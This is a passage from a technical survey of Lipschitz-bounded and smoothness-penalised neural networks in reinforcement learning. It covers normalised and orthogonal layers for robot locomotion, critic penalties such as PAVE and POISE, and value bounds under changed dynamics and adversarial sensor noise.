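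This loss arises because the product of the layer bounds overstates the network's true Lipschitz constant. In a rectifier network, capping each layer separately does not cause the loss. We can double one layer's weights and biases and halve the next layer's weights without changing the function, so separate caps allow the same functions as a cap on the product. Depth can make the loss worse. If a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.2, normalisation changes these factors to 1 and 0.1, and three such layers in a row shrink the second direction a thousandfold.

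Researchers also normalise critics, mainly to stabilise training.

### Normalised layers on a humanoid robot

The gradient penalty of Chen and colleagues needs second derivatives, which use GPU memory. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation of every policy layer. Their humanoid robot, TOCABI, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. The policy, trained with PPO in 4,096 parallel simulations, has two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and sends torques to 12 leg joints 250 times per second.

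Training took about 12.1 gigabytes of memory with spectral normalisation, roughly as much as with no smoothing, and 19.0 gigabytes with the gradient penalty. The freed memory allowed 8,192 simulations to run at once, which improved the reward reached after a given number of updates. In simulation, spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty smoothed about equally well. The average change in torque between steps was 27.4 without smoothing, 18.3 with smoothness terms in the reward, 9.8 with the gradient penalty and 9.3 with spectral normalisation. Tracking errors were similar.

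These results depend on the factor K on the last layer. The torque change was 21.3 with K = 1, 19.5 with K = 0.5, and the 9.3 above with K = 0.2. With K = 0.1 the policy failed to learn. Shin and colleagues suggest that a very low K reduces exploration. Another possible cause is that a walking robot is unstable, so its policy needs some minimum slope to keep it upright.

They also tried to relate K to the gradient of the action's log-probability, which the gradient penalty limits. With a fixed standard deviation σ = 0.2, they estimated that the gradient's squared norm stays below 4K²/σ² with 95% probability, which is 100 for K = 1. This estimate relies on a single Gaussian action lying within 2σ of its mean about 95% of the time. For 12 actions together, the corresponding distance is about 4.6σ, which raises the limit to about 526. The gradients measured during training nevertheless stayed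 below 100.

On the real robot, the policy without smoothing vibrated and failed to walk. The other policies completed three five-second tests. The tracking error is the squared difference between commanded and actual velocity.

| Torque change / tracking error | Walking forward | Turning | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness terms in the reward | 13.74 / 0.0181 | 10.74 / 0.0120 | 12.25 / 0.0229 |
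| Gradient penalty | 16.30 / 0.0155 | 4.48 / 0.0062 | 5.73 / 0.0373 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.43 / 0.0315 | 3.46 / 0.0154 | 5.96 / 0.0550 |

Spectral normalisation gave the smoothest torques in two of the three tests but the worst tracking in all three. In the combined test, the commands were 0.1 metres per second forward and 0.2 radians per second of turning, so a robot standing still would have an error of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, slightly less than the normalised policy's error. Part of the policy's error may come from the robot swaying with each step, so the robot may still have followed the command on average. But its joints moved 22% to 40% more slowly than with the gradient penalty, so some of the apparent smoothness and energy saving probably comes from moving less.

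### Layers that waste less of the bound

An orthogonal layer keeps every singular value of its matrix at 1, so no direction fades the way it can under spectral normalisation. Its matrix satisfies WᵀW = I or WWᵀ = I, depending on its shape. The Cayley transform produces such matrices from free parameters. For a square layer, take any matrix Z with Zᵀ = −Z and compute

W = (I − Z)(I + Z)⁻¹.

With two units, Z has one free number, t, in the top right corner and −t in the bottom left. For t = 0.5, W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. Every other t also gives a rotation, so gradient descent can change t freely. Each update requires a matrix inversion, which takes about eight times as much work when the layer's width doubles.

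Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which Prach and Lampert proposed in 2022, avoid the inversion. Each column i of an arbitrary matrix P is divided by √dᵢ, where dᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of that column's dot products with every column, including itself. Since 2|xᵢxⱼ| is never more than xᵢ² + xⱼ², the squared length of Px is at most d₁x₁² + d₂x₂² + …, so after the division the output is never longer than x. If the columns of P are orthogonal, the result is an orthogonal layer. Otherwise the formula may shrink the matrix more than necessary. For three columns of length 1 whose pairwise dot products are −0.4, the spectral norm ends up at 0.88, when a norm of 1 would satisfy the bound.

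Orthogonal matrices alone don't solve the problem with |x|, because they also have spectral norm 1 and the argument about kinks still applies. One solution is to replace the rectifier with an activation function that sorts its inputs. A first layer can turn x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (Zhou, Pereida and colleagues, 2021) uses this design because it gives an exact Lipschitz constant, whereas spectral normalisation gives only an upper bound. However, the constant is exact only if no layer is wider than the one before it. If a policy expands 4 state variables to 64 units, the design guarantees only that the constant is at most 1.

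Zhou and colleagues needed a proven bound because their network learns while the robot is moving. The network corrects the commands of a conventional controller so that the robot behaves like a reference model. They prove that the corrected system is stable if the network's Lipschitz constant is below 1/g, where g is an upper bound on how strongly the robot's state responds to its commands. With g = 4, for example, any constant below 0.25 guarantees stability, even if the network has learned the wrong corrections. They tested the method on a quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum in flight.

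### A sandwich layer by hand

The methods above bound each matrix and treat the activation function as a separate step. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, instead bound the matrices before and after the rectifiers together, using the same inequality as LipSDP. For rectifiers, their sandwich layer computes

output = √2 Aᵀ relu(√2 Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

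The condition means that the rows of the combined matrix [A B] have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, so a version of the Cayley transform for non-square matrices can produce this matrix. The general layer also has a learned scale for each hidden unit, which cancels out for rectifiers but matters for other activation functions, such as tanh.

To see that the layer's constant is at most 1, let the input change by d and the rectifier outputs by q. The rectifier inputs then change by √2 Bd, and the rectifier inequality gives ‖q‖² ≤ √2 (Bᵀq)·d. The squared change in the output is

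2‖Aᵀq‖² = 2‖q‖² − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ 2√2 (Bᵀq)·d − 2‖Bᵀq‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2 Bᵀq‖².

The last expression is never more than ‖d‖².

With one input and two hidden units, B can be the column (1, −1)/√2 and both rows of A can be (1, 0)/√2. The rows of [A B] are then (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (1, 0, −1)/√2, which have length 1 and are orthogonal, so the condition holds. Multiplying B by √2 gives the weights 1 and −1, so the rectifiers compute relu(x) and relu(−x). The first output adds them to give |x|, and the second is always 0. The layer therefore computes |x| with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 1, compared with a bound of 2 from the layer product.

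The sandwich layer's parameterisation is complete, meaning it can represent every network whose LipSDP bound is at most the chosen constant. Earlier, Pauli and colleagues enforced such bounds with an algorithm that combines fitting the data with solving a semidefinite program. Training a network built from sandwich layers requires only ordinary gradient descent.

| Layer | Constraint | Extra work per training update |
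|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Largest singular value is 1 | Two matrix-vector products |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | All singular values are 1 | A matrix inversion |
| AOL | Largest singular value is at most 1 | Multiplying a matrix by its transpose |
| Sandwich | AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I | A matrix inversion, with a second matrix to train |

In all four cases, the program can compute the final weights once after training, so the extra work doesn't slow down the robot.

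### Fitting sharp functions

A network with Lipschitz bound K can't fit a function whose Lipschitz constant exceeds K, whatever layers it uses. The common objection that bounded networks can't fit sharp changes is correct for these functions. A network may also fail to fit a function whose constant is well within K, and in that case the parameterisation is at fault.

In the earlier example of a cart moving along a line, the optimal policy was −10s, clipped to [−1, 1]. Its slope changes by 10 at each of two kinks, so a spectrally normalised network with one hidden layer needs K = 20 to represent it. With K = 10, the steepest ramp with flat ends that this network can represent has slope 5, which performs slightly worse. A sandwich layer can represent the optimal policy with K = 10. The normalised network can also do so if the program clips the action outside the network, because the network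 then needs to represent only a straight line.

The guarantee for sandwich layers, like LipSDP's, ignores the biases, which limits a network with one hidden layer to a total slope change of 2K. The W-shaped function ||x| − 1| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a total slope change of 6, so a network with one hidden layer would need K = 3 to represent it. Two hidden layers need only K = 1, since each can compute one of the absolute values.

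To find out whether the constant or the type of layer is limiting a policy that performs badly, one can compare the bound K with the policy's largest Jacobian norm in sampled states. If the norm is close to K, the constant is probably too low. If it is far below K, a different type of layer may perform better with the same bound. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester found that the choice of layer mattered in experiments on a pendulum and the video game Pong. Comparing the norm with K cannot detect when a network can represent a good policy but fails to learn it.

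Wei and colleagues accept some loss of expressiveness because known Lipschitz bounds help them verify that a controller is stable. They train two networks, a controller and a Lyapunov function, which proves stability by decreasing along every trajectory. A Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive constant, so it can be scaled down to fit any Lipschitz bound K. But scaling a controller changes its behaviour, and they recommend a larger K if the controller is too cautious.

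### A limit that depends on the state

LipsNet, which Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, proposed for control tasks, learns a separate limit for each state instead of using one global K. It computes

π(s) = K(s) · g(s) / (‖J(s)‖ + ε),

where g is an ordinary network, J is its Jacobian, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and K(s) comes from a second network. A penalty on K(s) keeps the limit low where the task doesn't need a steep policy. The program has to compute the Jacobian for every action, even after training, which slows the policy down.

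The formula guarantees less than the layers above. If g is a rectifier network and K is constant, the Jacobian is constant within each linear piece, so dividing by its norm limits the slope there to K. But the norm can jump at the border between two pieces, and the output can then jump too. For example, g(s) = 1 + s + relu(s) has slope 1 to the left of 0 and slope 2 to the right. With K = 1 and a negligible ε, the normalised function approaches 1 from the left and 0.5 from the right, so it is discontinuous at 0 even though g is continuous.

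The policy's slope can also exceed K(s) because K(s) varies with the state. If K(s) = 1 + s and the normalised network is 10 + s, their product has slope 11 at s = 0, where K is only 1. The penalty on K therefore encourages a smooth policy but does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound. Song and colleagues found experimentally that LipsNet's actions were significantly smoother than those of an ordinary network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, later reported even smoother actions with a network based on differential equations. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent test of LipsNet.

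Another way to make the Jacobian easy to compute is to simplify the policy. The network in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) receives only information about the task, such as the current phase of a motion, and outputs a matrix. The action is this matrix times the character's state, so the matrix is the Jacobian with respect to the state. The method penalises the matrix's size, but capping its spectral norm would also give a hard bound for each moment of the task. The policy has to be linear in the state at every moment, which excludes many controllers that an ordinary network could learn.

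### LipsNet++

Actions can fluctuate because the policy is steep or because its observations are noisy. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses these causes separately, with a filter followed by a controller. The filter takes the most recent observations, splits them into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies each frequency by a learned factor and transforms the result back. A penalty pushes the factors towards zero, so the filter keeps only the frequencies that help the policy earn reward.

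With two observations, the transform gives their sum and difference. If the filter keeps the sum and removes the difference, both observations become their average. Sensor noise that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 then disappears, but a real jump from 0 to 1 at first appears as a change of only 0.5. Any such filter delays some information, but LipsNet++ trains the filter and the controller together, so the controller can adapt to the delay.

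The LipsNet++ controller is an ordinary network trained with a penalty on its Jacobian norm. Unlike LipsNet, it doesn't divide its output by this norm, so it avoids LipsNet's jumps and the extra computation for each action, but it also has no preset limit on the Lipschitz constant. *FlipNet* (2025), an anonymous conference submission with the same two components as LipsNet++, calls the Jacobian norm an approximation of the Lipschitz constant. LipsNet++ therefore belongs with the penalty methods, despite its name.

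Song and colleagues report state-of-the-art smoothness and robustness to noise in simulation and on real miniature vehicles. According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, they added artificial noise to the vehicles' sensors, and in one very noisy run the vehicle with an ordinary network crashed while the one with LipsNet++ finished the task. One crash is weak evidence of how often either network fails. A comparison with an ordinary network also can't separate the effect of the filter from that of a smoother policy.

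### Different limits in different directions

A robot may need to hold its height firmly but yield when someone pulls its hand, and a single Lipschitz constant K can't set separate limits for the two. Multiplying the output of a network with Lipschitz constant 1 by a fixed matrix is a simple way to build in such limits. With the matrix diag(1, 5), for example, the first action can change by at most 1 per unit of state and the second by at most 5.

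He and Nakamura derive their limits from a stiffness set by the designer, who specifies how strongly a hand or the centre of mass may resist displacement in each direction. The program converts this into a limit on the joint stiffness K(I − αJ), where K here is the stiffness of the low-level controller and J is the policy's slope. For a single joint with K = 100 and α = 0.25, a stiffness of at most 40 requires J to lie between 2.4 and 5.6. The limit therefore requires a steep policy, since a Lipschitz constant of 2 would allow the stiffness to fall only to 50. As printed, the paper's formula limits a single joint's stiffness to the square root of the specified value, so the units don't match. The numbers here use the intended limit.

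The method penalises the policy only when it exceeds the limit, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid stepping in place, the joint stiffness stayed within the limit in all sampled directions, while a policy with a single Lipschitz limit exceeded it periodically. But when a 40-newton load pulled on the hand of a standing robot, the measured stiffness was about 400 newtons per metre for a stated maximum of 200, and about 1,000 for a maximum of 1,000.

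In simulated walking, the direction-dependent limits reduced action jitter by 23% to 27% compared with no limit, and a single limit reduced it by 15%. But the jitter of the joint velocities rose by 10% to 21%.

On the real robot, He and Nakamura dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight attached to the hand by a rope. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the stiffness limit and 2.4 seconds without it. The limit also roughly halved fluctuations in the robot's rate of rotation when it stepped onto foam pads. They didn't test a single Lipschitz limit on the hardware, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from treating directions differently.

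## Smoothing the value function

Researchers also smooth the critic, for two main reasons. First, the actor learns from the critic, so a badly shaped critic can make the actor jitter. Second, if a policy's value changes slowly with the state, small differences between the simulator and the real robot should reduce return only slightly. A few methods smooth the critic for other reasons. For example, *HG2P* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) penalises the slope of Q partly to avoid overestimating the value of unfamiliar states.

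### How the critic sets the slope of the best action

Suppose that the critic has a single best action a*(s) in every state, and that this action lies strictly inside the allowed range. Q then has a peak there, so its slope in the action is zero:

∂Q/∂a (s, a*(s)) = 0.

This equation holds in neighbouring states too, so its left side stays at zero as s changes. The state affects the left side directly and also through a*(s), and these two effects must cancel. By the chain rule,

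Q_sa + Q_aa · da*/ds = 0, and therefore da*/ds = −Q_aa⁻¹ Q_sa.

Q_aa is the action Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the action. Q_sa contains the mixed derivatives, which describe how the slope of Q in the action changes with the state. If Q curves downwards by at least μ in every action direction and Q_sa has a spectral norm of at most M, the best action changes by at most M/μ per unit change of state. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) derive this bound in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* and base a method on it.

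Flattening a critic can make the policy more sensitive to the state. For the critic Q(s, a) = −(μ/2)a² + Msa, the slope in the action is −μa + Ms, which is zero at the best action, a = Ms/μ. With M = 2 and μ = 4, the best action changes with the state at a rate of 0.5. Lowering μ to 0.4 makes Q flatter. For states and actions between −1 and 1, its steepest slope in the action falls from 6 to 2.4, and its steepest slope in the state stays at 2. But near s = 0 the best action now changes at a rate of 5, ten times as fast as before, because Q curves less around its peak and a small change in the state moves the peak further.

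The formula also explains why SR²L's critic variant and L2C2's value term do not necessarily smooth the actor. Scaling Q down lowers these penalties but leaves M/μ unchanged.

### How often the assumptions hold

The derivation applies to a single peak, so it does not cover the jumps between peaks described earlier. For example, Q(s, a) = −(a² − 1)² + 0.1sa has peaks near a = −1 and a = 1. At s = 0, M is 0.1 and the curvature at both peaks is 8, so M/μ is only 0.0125. The best action still jumps from −1 to 1 as s increases past 0.

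The derivation also fails if the best action is at a motor's limit, since Q can still be rising there. Lee and colleagues say that this is rare in practice, but *POISE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reports that with TD3 and no penalty, 24% to 32% of actions were within 0.05 of the limits of −1 and 1 on four of six simulated tasks.

Unpenalised critics often lack the required curvature as well. Lee and colleagues computed the action Hessian along the test runs of trained TD3 agents. On five of six tasks, Q curved downwards in every action direction in only 14% to 47% of the visited states. On the sixth, a simple two-joint arm called Reacher, it did so in every visited state. They measured this at the actions the agents took, which need not be the best ones. *POISE* reports a stricter check at the critic's best action, which also required that action to be inside its range and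 the peak not to switch in the next step. Unpenalised critics met all these conditions in at most 25% of states on the same five tasks, and in 81% on Reacher.

The actor may also be far from the peak it is supposed to follow. In *POISE*, the typical distance between the action taken and the peak reached by climbing the critic from that action was more than 1 on the hopper, the walker and the ant. The M/μ bound therefore indicates which properties of a critic are worth changing, but it can't certify the slope of a trained actor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and present the bound as motivation for their penalties.

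### PAVE's three penalties

Their method, PAVE, leaves the actor's loss unchanged and adds three terms to the critic's. If g(s, a) is the gradient of Q with respect to the action, the terms are the batch averages of:

- ‖g(s + ε, a) − g(s, a)‖², where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01
- ‖g(s_t, a_t) − g(s_{t+1}, a_t)‖², which compares successive states under the same action
- max(0, vᵀQ_aa v + 1), where v is a random vector whose entries are 1 or −1.

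For the quadratic Q above, the terms are M²ε², M² times the squared change in state, and max(0, 1 − μ). The first two penalize large M, and the third penalizes μ below 1. Without the third term, the critic could minimize the other two by becoming flat everywhere.

The curvature term is weaker when the action has several components, because it controls the total curvature, while the bound depends on the flattest direction. For example, if Q_aa is diagonal with entries −5 and 3, Q curves upwards along the second component and has no peak. Every choice of v still gives −5 + 3 = −2, so the penalty is zero.

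PAVE also needs a critic with usable second derivatives. A network of rectifiers is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Lee and colleagues replaced the rectifier with SiLU, the smooth function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), in all the methods they compared.

Lee and colleagues trained five agents for each combination of method and task. With TD3, PAVE had the lowest oscillation score on all six tasks. On the hopper, the score fell from 2.72 to 0.95 and the average return rose from 3,056 to 3,305. On the walker, the score fell from 1.99 to 1.27 and the return rose from 4,834 to 5,563. With SAC, PAVE was the smoothest on only two tasks, and ASAP was smoother on all three walking robots. They chose PAVE's three weights separately for each task but used a single Grad-CAPS weight for all tasks, so small differences between the methods may come from tuning.

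PAVE changed the critics as intended. On the hopper, the largest mixed derivative fell from 8,831 to 934. The share of states with the required curvature rose to between 64% and 100% across the tasks. CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP left this share roughly unchanged on most tasks, so they smoothed the actor without correcting the critic's curvature. Adding CAPS to PAVE on the lunar lander brought no further improvement.

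Lee and colleagues also tried a plain penalty on the size of Q's action gradient. On the lunar lander, the penalty raised the oscillation score from 1.81 to 2.12 at the lowest weight and to 3.30 at a weight of 1. This result agrees with the warning about flat critics, though Lee and colleagues did not measure how broad the peaks became. On the walker, the highest weight lowered the score to 0.49, but the return fell sharply to 484. A critic with spectral normalisation learned neither task.

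The evidence is mixed on whether the curvature term is essential. The first two penalties alone lowered the oscillation score from 1.99 to 1.50 in an ablation on the walker, but raised it from 1.83 to 2.10 in another ablation on different hardware. Lee and colleagues cite the second result as confirmation that lowering M is not enough, but the first result is evidence against that claim. All three penalties together gave the lowest score in both ablations, at 1.27 and 1.48.

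PAVE slows training but not the finished policy, because the critic isn't used after training. TD3 took 0.99 to 1.38 times as long to reach its final performance with PAVE as without it.

### POISE and the movement of the best action

PAVE penalises M and μ separately, so it doesn't measure how far the best action moves. If a step changes the action gradient by 0.2, the best action moves by 0.2/4 = 0.05 when the curvature in that direction is 4, but by 0.2/0.1 = 2 when the curvature is 0.1. PAVE's second term, the squared change in the gradient, is 0.04 in both cases.

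POISE combines the two quantities. Let u be the change in the action gradient from one state to the next, and let B = −Q_aa be the curvature at the old best action. For a small change of state, the peak moves by about B⁻¹u. If the agent keeps the old action anyway, it loses about

½ uᵀB⁻¹u

of the critic's value. In the example, the loss is 0.005 when the curvature is 4 and 0.2 when it is 0.1. POISE penalises uᵀB⁻¹u, twice this loss, so a gradient change costs more in a flat direction than in a sharply curved one. It has one weight to tune instead of PAVE's three.

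In states where Q curves upwards, B has negative eigenvalues, and the formula would reward the critic for curving the wrong way. POISE therefore uses the absolute values of the eigenvalues. It also replaces very small ones with a tenth of the average, because dividing by them would make the penalty extremely large.

Finally, POISE multiplies the penalty by the critic's average curvature. If all rewards become ten times larger, the penalty and the critic's squared error then both grow a hundredfold, so the balance between them stays the same. In a lunar lander test with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, POISE's oscillation score stayed between 0.18 and 0.27, while PAVE's rose from 0.28 to 1.37.

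POISE compares successive states, and also compares each state with an artificial neighbour. It builds the neighbour from the observed change of state by randomly flipping the sign of each variable's change, so the designer doesn't have to choose a noise level. Leaving out these neighbours raised the oscillation score by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 on three tasks.

*POISE* reports a new comparison in which every method was trained with the same five random seeds. The results below are for TD3 and omit Reacher because its actions were already smooth without a penalty.

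| Return / oscillation score | Lunar lander | Pendulum | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 214 / 1.58 | −154.5 / 1.90 | 3,595 / 2.65 | 4,596 / 1.82 | 4,856 / 2.16 |
| Grad-CAPS | 206 / 0.86 | −155.1 / 1.02 | 3,164 / 1.27 | 5,049 / 1.34 | 5,500 / 1.79 |
| PAVE | 252 / 0.70 | −153.6 / 0.41 | 2,840 / 1.04 | 5,501 / 1.49 | 5,583 / 1.77 |
| POISE | 240 / 0.11 | −154.4 / 0.27 | 3,208 / 0.56 | 4,503 / 0.36 | 5,559 / 0.73 |

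Over all six tasks, POISE reduced the oscillation score by an average factor of 5.9, and PAVE reduced it by a factor of 2.2. PAVE was the smoothest of the four older methods on three tasks, compared with six in its own paper, and its return on the hopper was well below that of the unpenalised agent. POISE also had a lower return than the unpenalised agent on the hopper, and it had the lowest return of the penalised methods on the walker.

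The weights for POISE in this table were chosen on the same runs that the table reports, which favours POISE. But *POISE* also gives results for a single rule for setting the weight, fixed beforehand on other random seeds. With this rule, POISE was still the smoothest penalised method on all six TD3 tasks, but its return on four of them was lower than with the individually chosen weights. On the hopper, the return was 2,672, about a quarter below the unpenalised agent's.

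With SAC, POISE divided the oscillation score by only 2.3 on average. *POISE* plausibly attributes this to SAC training the actor towards a distribution of good actions. The average of that distribution changes gradually even where the single best action jumps from one peak to another, so a smoother critic has less roughness to remove.

POISE seems to work mainly by sharpening the critic's peaks. In an ablation that treated the curvature in the penalty as a constant, training could reduce only the gradient change u, and the oscillation scores on three tasks stayed near those of the unpenalised agents. Another variant, which penalised the squared movement of the peak without weighting it by value, gave even smoother actions, but the return on the walker fell from 4,503 to 2,583.

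The link from the critic's peak to the robot's action is less certain. On critics trained with POISE, the formula ranked the peak's movements well, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 1.00. Across 150 critics trained without POISE, it predicted changes in the executed action slightly worse than the size of u alone, with an average rank correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.64. The actor can lag far behind the critic's peak, so its action doesn't have to change when the peak moves.

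POISE made each training update 2.9 to 5.7 times slower than plain TD3. The slowdown was largest for the ant, which has eight action dimensions. No task had more than eight, and all were simulated.

### How much changed dynamics can alter a policy's value

The second reason for smoothing a value function concerns a robot whose real dynamics differ from the simulation. Keep the policy fixed. Let V be its value under the original dynamics and V̂ its value under the changed ones, and assume that the reward for each state and action stays the same. In each state, the two dynamics give two distributions of the next state, P and P̂. Let W be the largest Wasserstein distance between them in any state. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

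V̂(s) − V(s) = γ E_P̂[V̂ − V] + γ (E_P̂[V] − E_P[V]).

Let D be the largest difference between V̂ and V in any state. The first term is then at most γD. The second is at most γL_V W, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, because moving probability by an average distance W changes the average of V by at most L_V W. So D ≤ γD + γL_V W, which rearranges to

D ≤ γL_V W / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, L_V = 2 and W = 0.01, the policy's value changes by at most 1.98. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100, so the policy loses at most about 2% of that maximum.

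The bound can be exact. Suppose a robot stands still on a line and earns 0.02 per step for every metre of its position s. Its value is then 2s, so L_V = 2. If the changed dynamics push the robot back by 0.01 metres per step, its reward is 0.0002 lower after one step, 0.0004 lower after two, and so on. The discounted total of these losses is 1.98, which equals the bound.

A Lipschitz penalty on the critic does not make a given policy more robust to changed dynamics, because the policy's return does not depend on the critic. L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's true value function, and the penalty changes only the estimate. In the example, a penalty might flatten the critic's slope from 2 to 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.495, but the robot still loses 1.98.

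Any gain must therefore come from training, where the altered critic leads the actor to a different policy, which may be more or less robust. Suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge or take a longer, safer path. The true value drops sharply at the edge of the bridge, and a smooth critic has to spread out the drop. If the critic lowers its estimate for states on the bridge, the robot may learn to take the safer path. If it raises its estimate for states beyond the edge, the robot may learn to walk closer to the edge.

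### Smoother critics in adversarial training

*Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2024) gives a more specific reason to expect smoothing to help in robust reinforcement learning, which trains a policy for the worst dynamics within a given range. The changed dynamics can move each next state by up to ε, so the critic's training target uses the lowest value within ε of the expected next state. The search for this value relies on the critic that is still being trained. If the critic's slopes are large and wrong early in training, the worst case it finds will be wrong too.

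An earlier method, SC-SAC, estimates the lowest nearby value from the critic's gradient alone. If the gradient is (3, −4) and ε is 0.005, it subtracts 0.005 × (3 + 4) = 0.035 from the value. Chen and colleagues instead move the state by −0.005 in the first variable and 0.005 in the second, and evaluate the critic again at this point. Their method, ELVEn-SAC, also adds the penalty

λ (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))²

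to the critic's loss, where ŝ is the state s after such a move. The actor's loss uses the critic's value at ŝ as well.

The penalty also weakens the adversary. If the critic has Lipschitz constant K, its lowest value within distance ε of the original input is at most Kε below its value at that input. With K = 2 and ε = 0.005, the adversary can lower the value by at most 0.01, and as K approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary training. A useful penalty has to remove slopes that come from errors in the critic while keeping those that reflect real differences in value.

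Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by extending the earlier bound on the optimal value function to the worst dynamics in the range. The bound still requires γL < 1, where L is now the largest Lipschitz constant of any dynamics in the range. They acknowledge that the dynamics violate the Lipschitz assumption when their simulated robots' feet hit the ground.

They compared ELVEn-SAC with SC-SAC and plain SAC on four simulated robots. For each method and robot, they trained four agents for a million steps in the unchanged simulator and then tested them under 121 combinations of body mass and friction. The table shows each robust method's average score against plain SAC over all the combinations. A method scores 1 for a combination if its return was significantly higher than SAC's, −1 if significantly lower, and 0 otherwise.

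| Comparison with plain SAC | Ant | Cheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-SAC | −0.215 | 0.107 | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| ELVEn-SAC | 0.017 | −0.033 | 0.818 | 0.628 |

ELVEn-SAC clearly beat plain SAC on the walker and the hopper but made almost no difference on the ant and the cheetah. It also got significantly higher returns than SAC on the walker and the hopper in the unchanged simulator. The table therefore doesn't separate robustness from better learning, because a policy that is better everywhere scores high in this comparison even if it loses just as much return as SAC when the mass or friction changes.

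The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. Each test used 160 episodes per method, but these came from only four training runs, with the agent saved at four points near the end of each run. Episodes from the same run tend to succeed or fail together, so four runs provide little evidence about how another run would turn out, however many episodes each contributes.

The most direct evidence for the penalty comes from the hopper. With ε at 0.007 or 0.01, SC-SAC performed worse than at smaller values, whereas ELVEn-SAC became more robust as λ increased and eventually surpassed SC-SAC. Only λ changed across these ELVEn-SAC runs, so the improvement probably comes from the penalty. But Chen and colleagues never added the penalty to plain SAC. It may help only because adversarial training relies so heavily on the critic's gradient, in which case it would do little for a policy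 trained normally.

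## Robustness to noisy and adversarial observations

Sensors drift, lag and pick up noise, and an attacker may alter their readings. These perturbations change the policy's input but not the true state. A small Lipschitz constant for the policy limits the error in each action, but the resulting loss of return also depends on the environment.

### A single decision

An observation error of ε changes a policy's action by at most Lε, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and this bound also applies to delayed readings. *STA* (2026) studies attacks that delay one sensor of a driving policy, and defines ε as how much that sensor's reading changed during the delay. For the same policy, an old camera image therefore does little harm while the car is stationary but can do much more in a fast turn.

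With discrete actions, the safe distance is the gap between the two highest scores divided by 2L, as shown earlier. For example, a gap of 0.4 and L = 5 give a safe distance of 0.04. Halving all the scores halves both L and the gap, so the safe distance stays at 0.04. Reducing L therefore helps a discrete policy only if the gap shrinks by a smaller factor.

The safe distance also depends on the norm used to measure the error. Nobody would see a change of 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel of an 84 by 84 image, but it moves the image by 84/255, or about 0.33, in Euclidean distance, which is eight times the safe distance above.

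### The same error in a closed loop

Suppose a system follows x′ = 1.2x + u and the policy is u = −k(x + e), where e is the sensor error and never exceeds ε in size. The policy's Lipschitz constant is k. Substituting the action gives

x′ = (1.2 − k)x − ke.

The system is stable if |1.2 − k| is below 1, so k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. In the long run, the worst sequence of errors can push x as far as kε/(1 − |1.2 − k|) from zero. The last column of the table is the standard deviation of x when the errors are instead random and independent, with standard deviation σ.

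| Slope k | Largest error in one action | Worst long-run deviation | Deviation under random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3ε | 3ε | 0.69σ |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε | 1.2σ |
| 1.8 | 1.8ε | 4.5ε | 2.25σ |

The flattest of these policies makes the smallest error in each action, but its worst deviation is 2.5 times that of the policy with k = 1.2. It corrects deviations so slowly that a sensor that always reads ε too high pushes x down to −3ε. The steepest policy overshoots, and its deviation is largest when the sensor error changes sign at every step.

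The best policy slope is about 0.37 against random errors, which partly cancel out under a flat policy, and 1.2 against worst-case errors. The policy that does best in a test with random noise can therefore differ from the one that does best in a test with an adversary.

A policy that acts on wrong observations is in effect a slightly different policy, so we can bound its loss of return with the result of Maran and colleagues on imitators. The loss is at most L_Q L_π ε/(1 − γ), where L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of Q in the action. With L_Q = 2, L_π = 4, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 8. However, L_Q also depends on the policy and environment together, and reducing L_π can increase it.

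### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent in state s, for example all those within ε of s in every variable. The adversary picks an observation from B(s), the agent acts on it, and the environment moves on from the true state s. In the previous section, by contrast, the agent sees the true state but the environment's dynamics change.

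For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state is the minimum, over all observations in B(s) that the adversary can choose, of the expected reward plus γ times the worst-case value of the next state. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation converges to a single solution.

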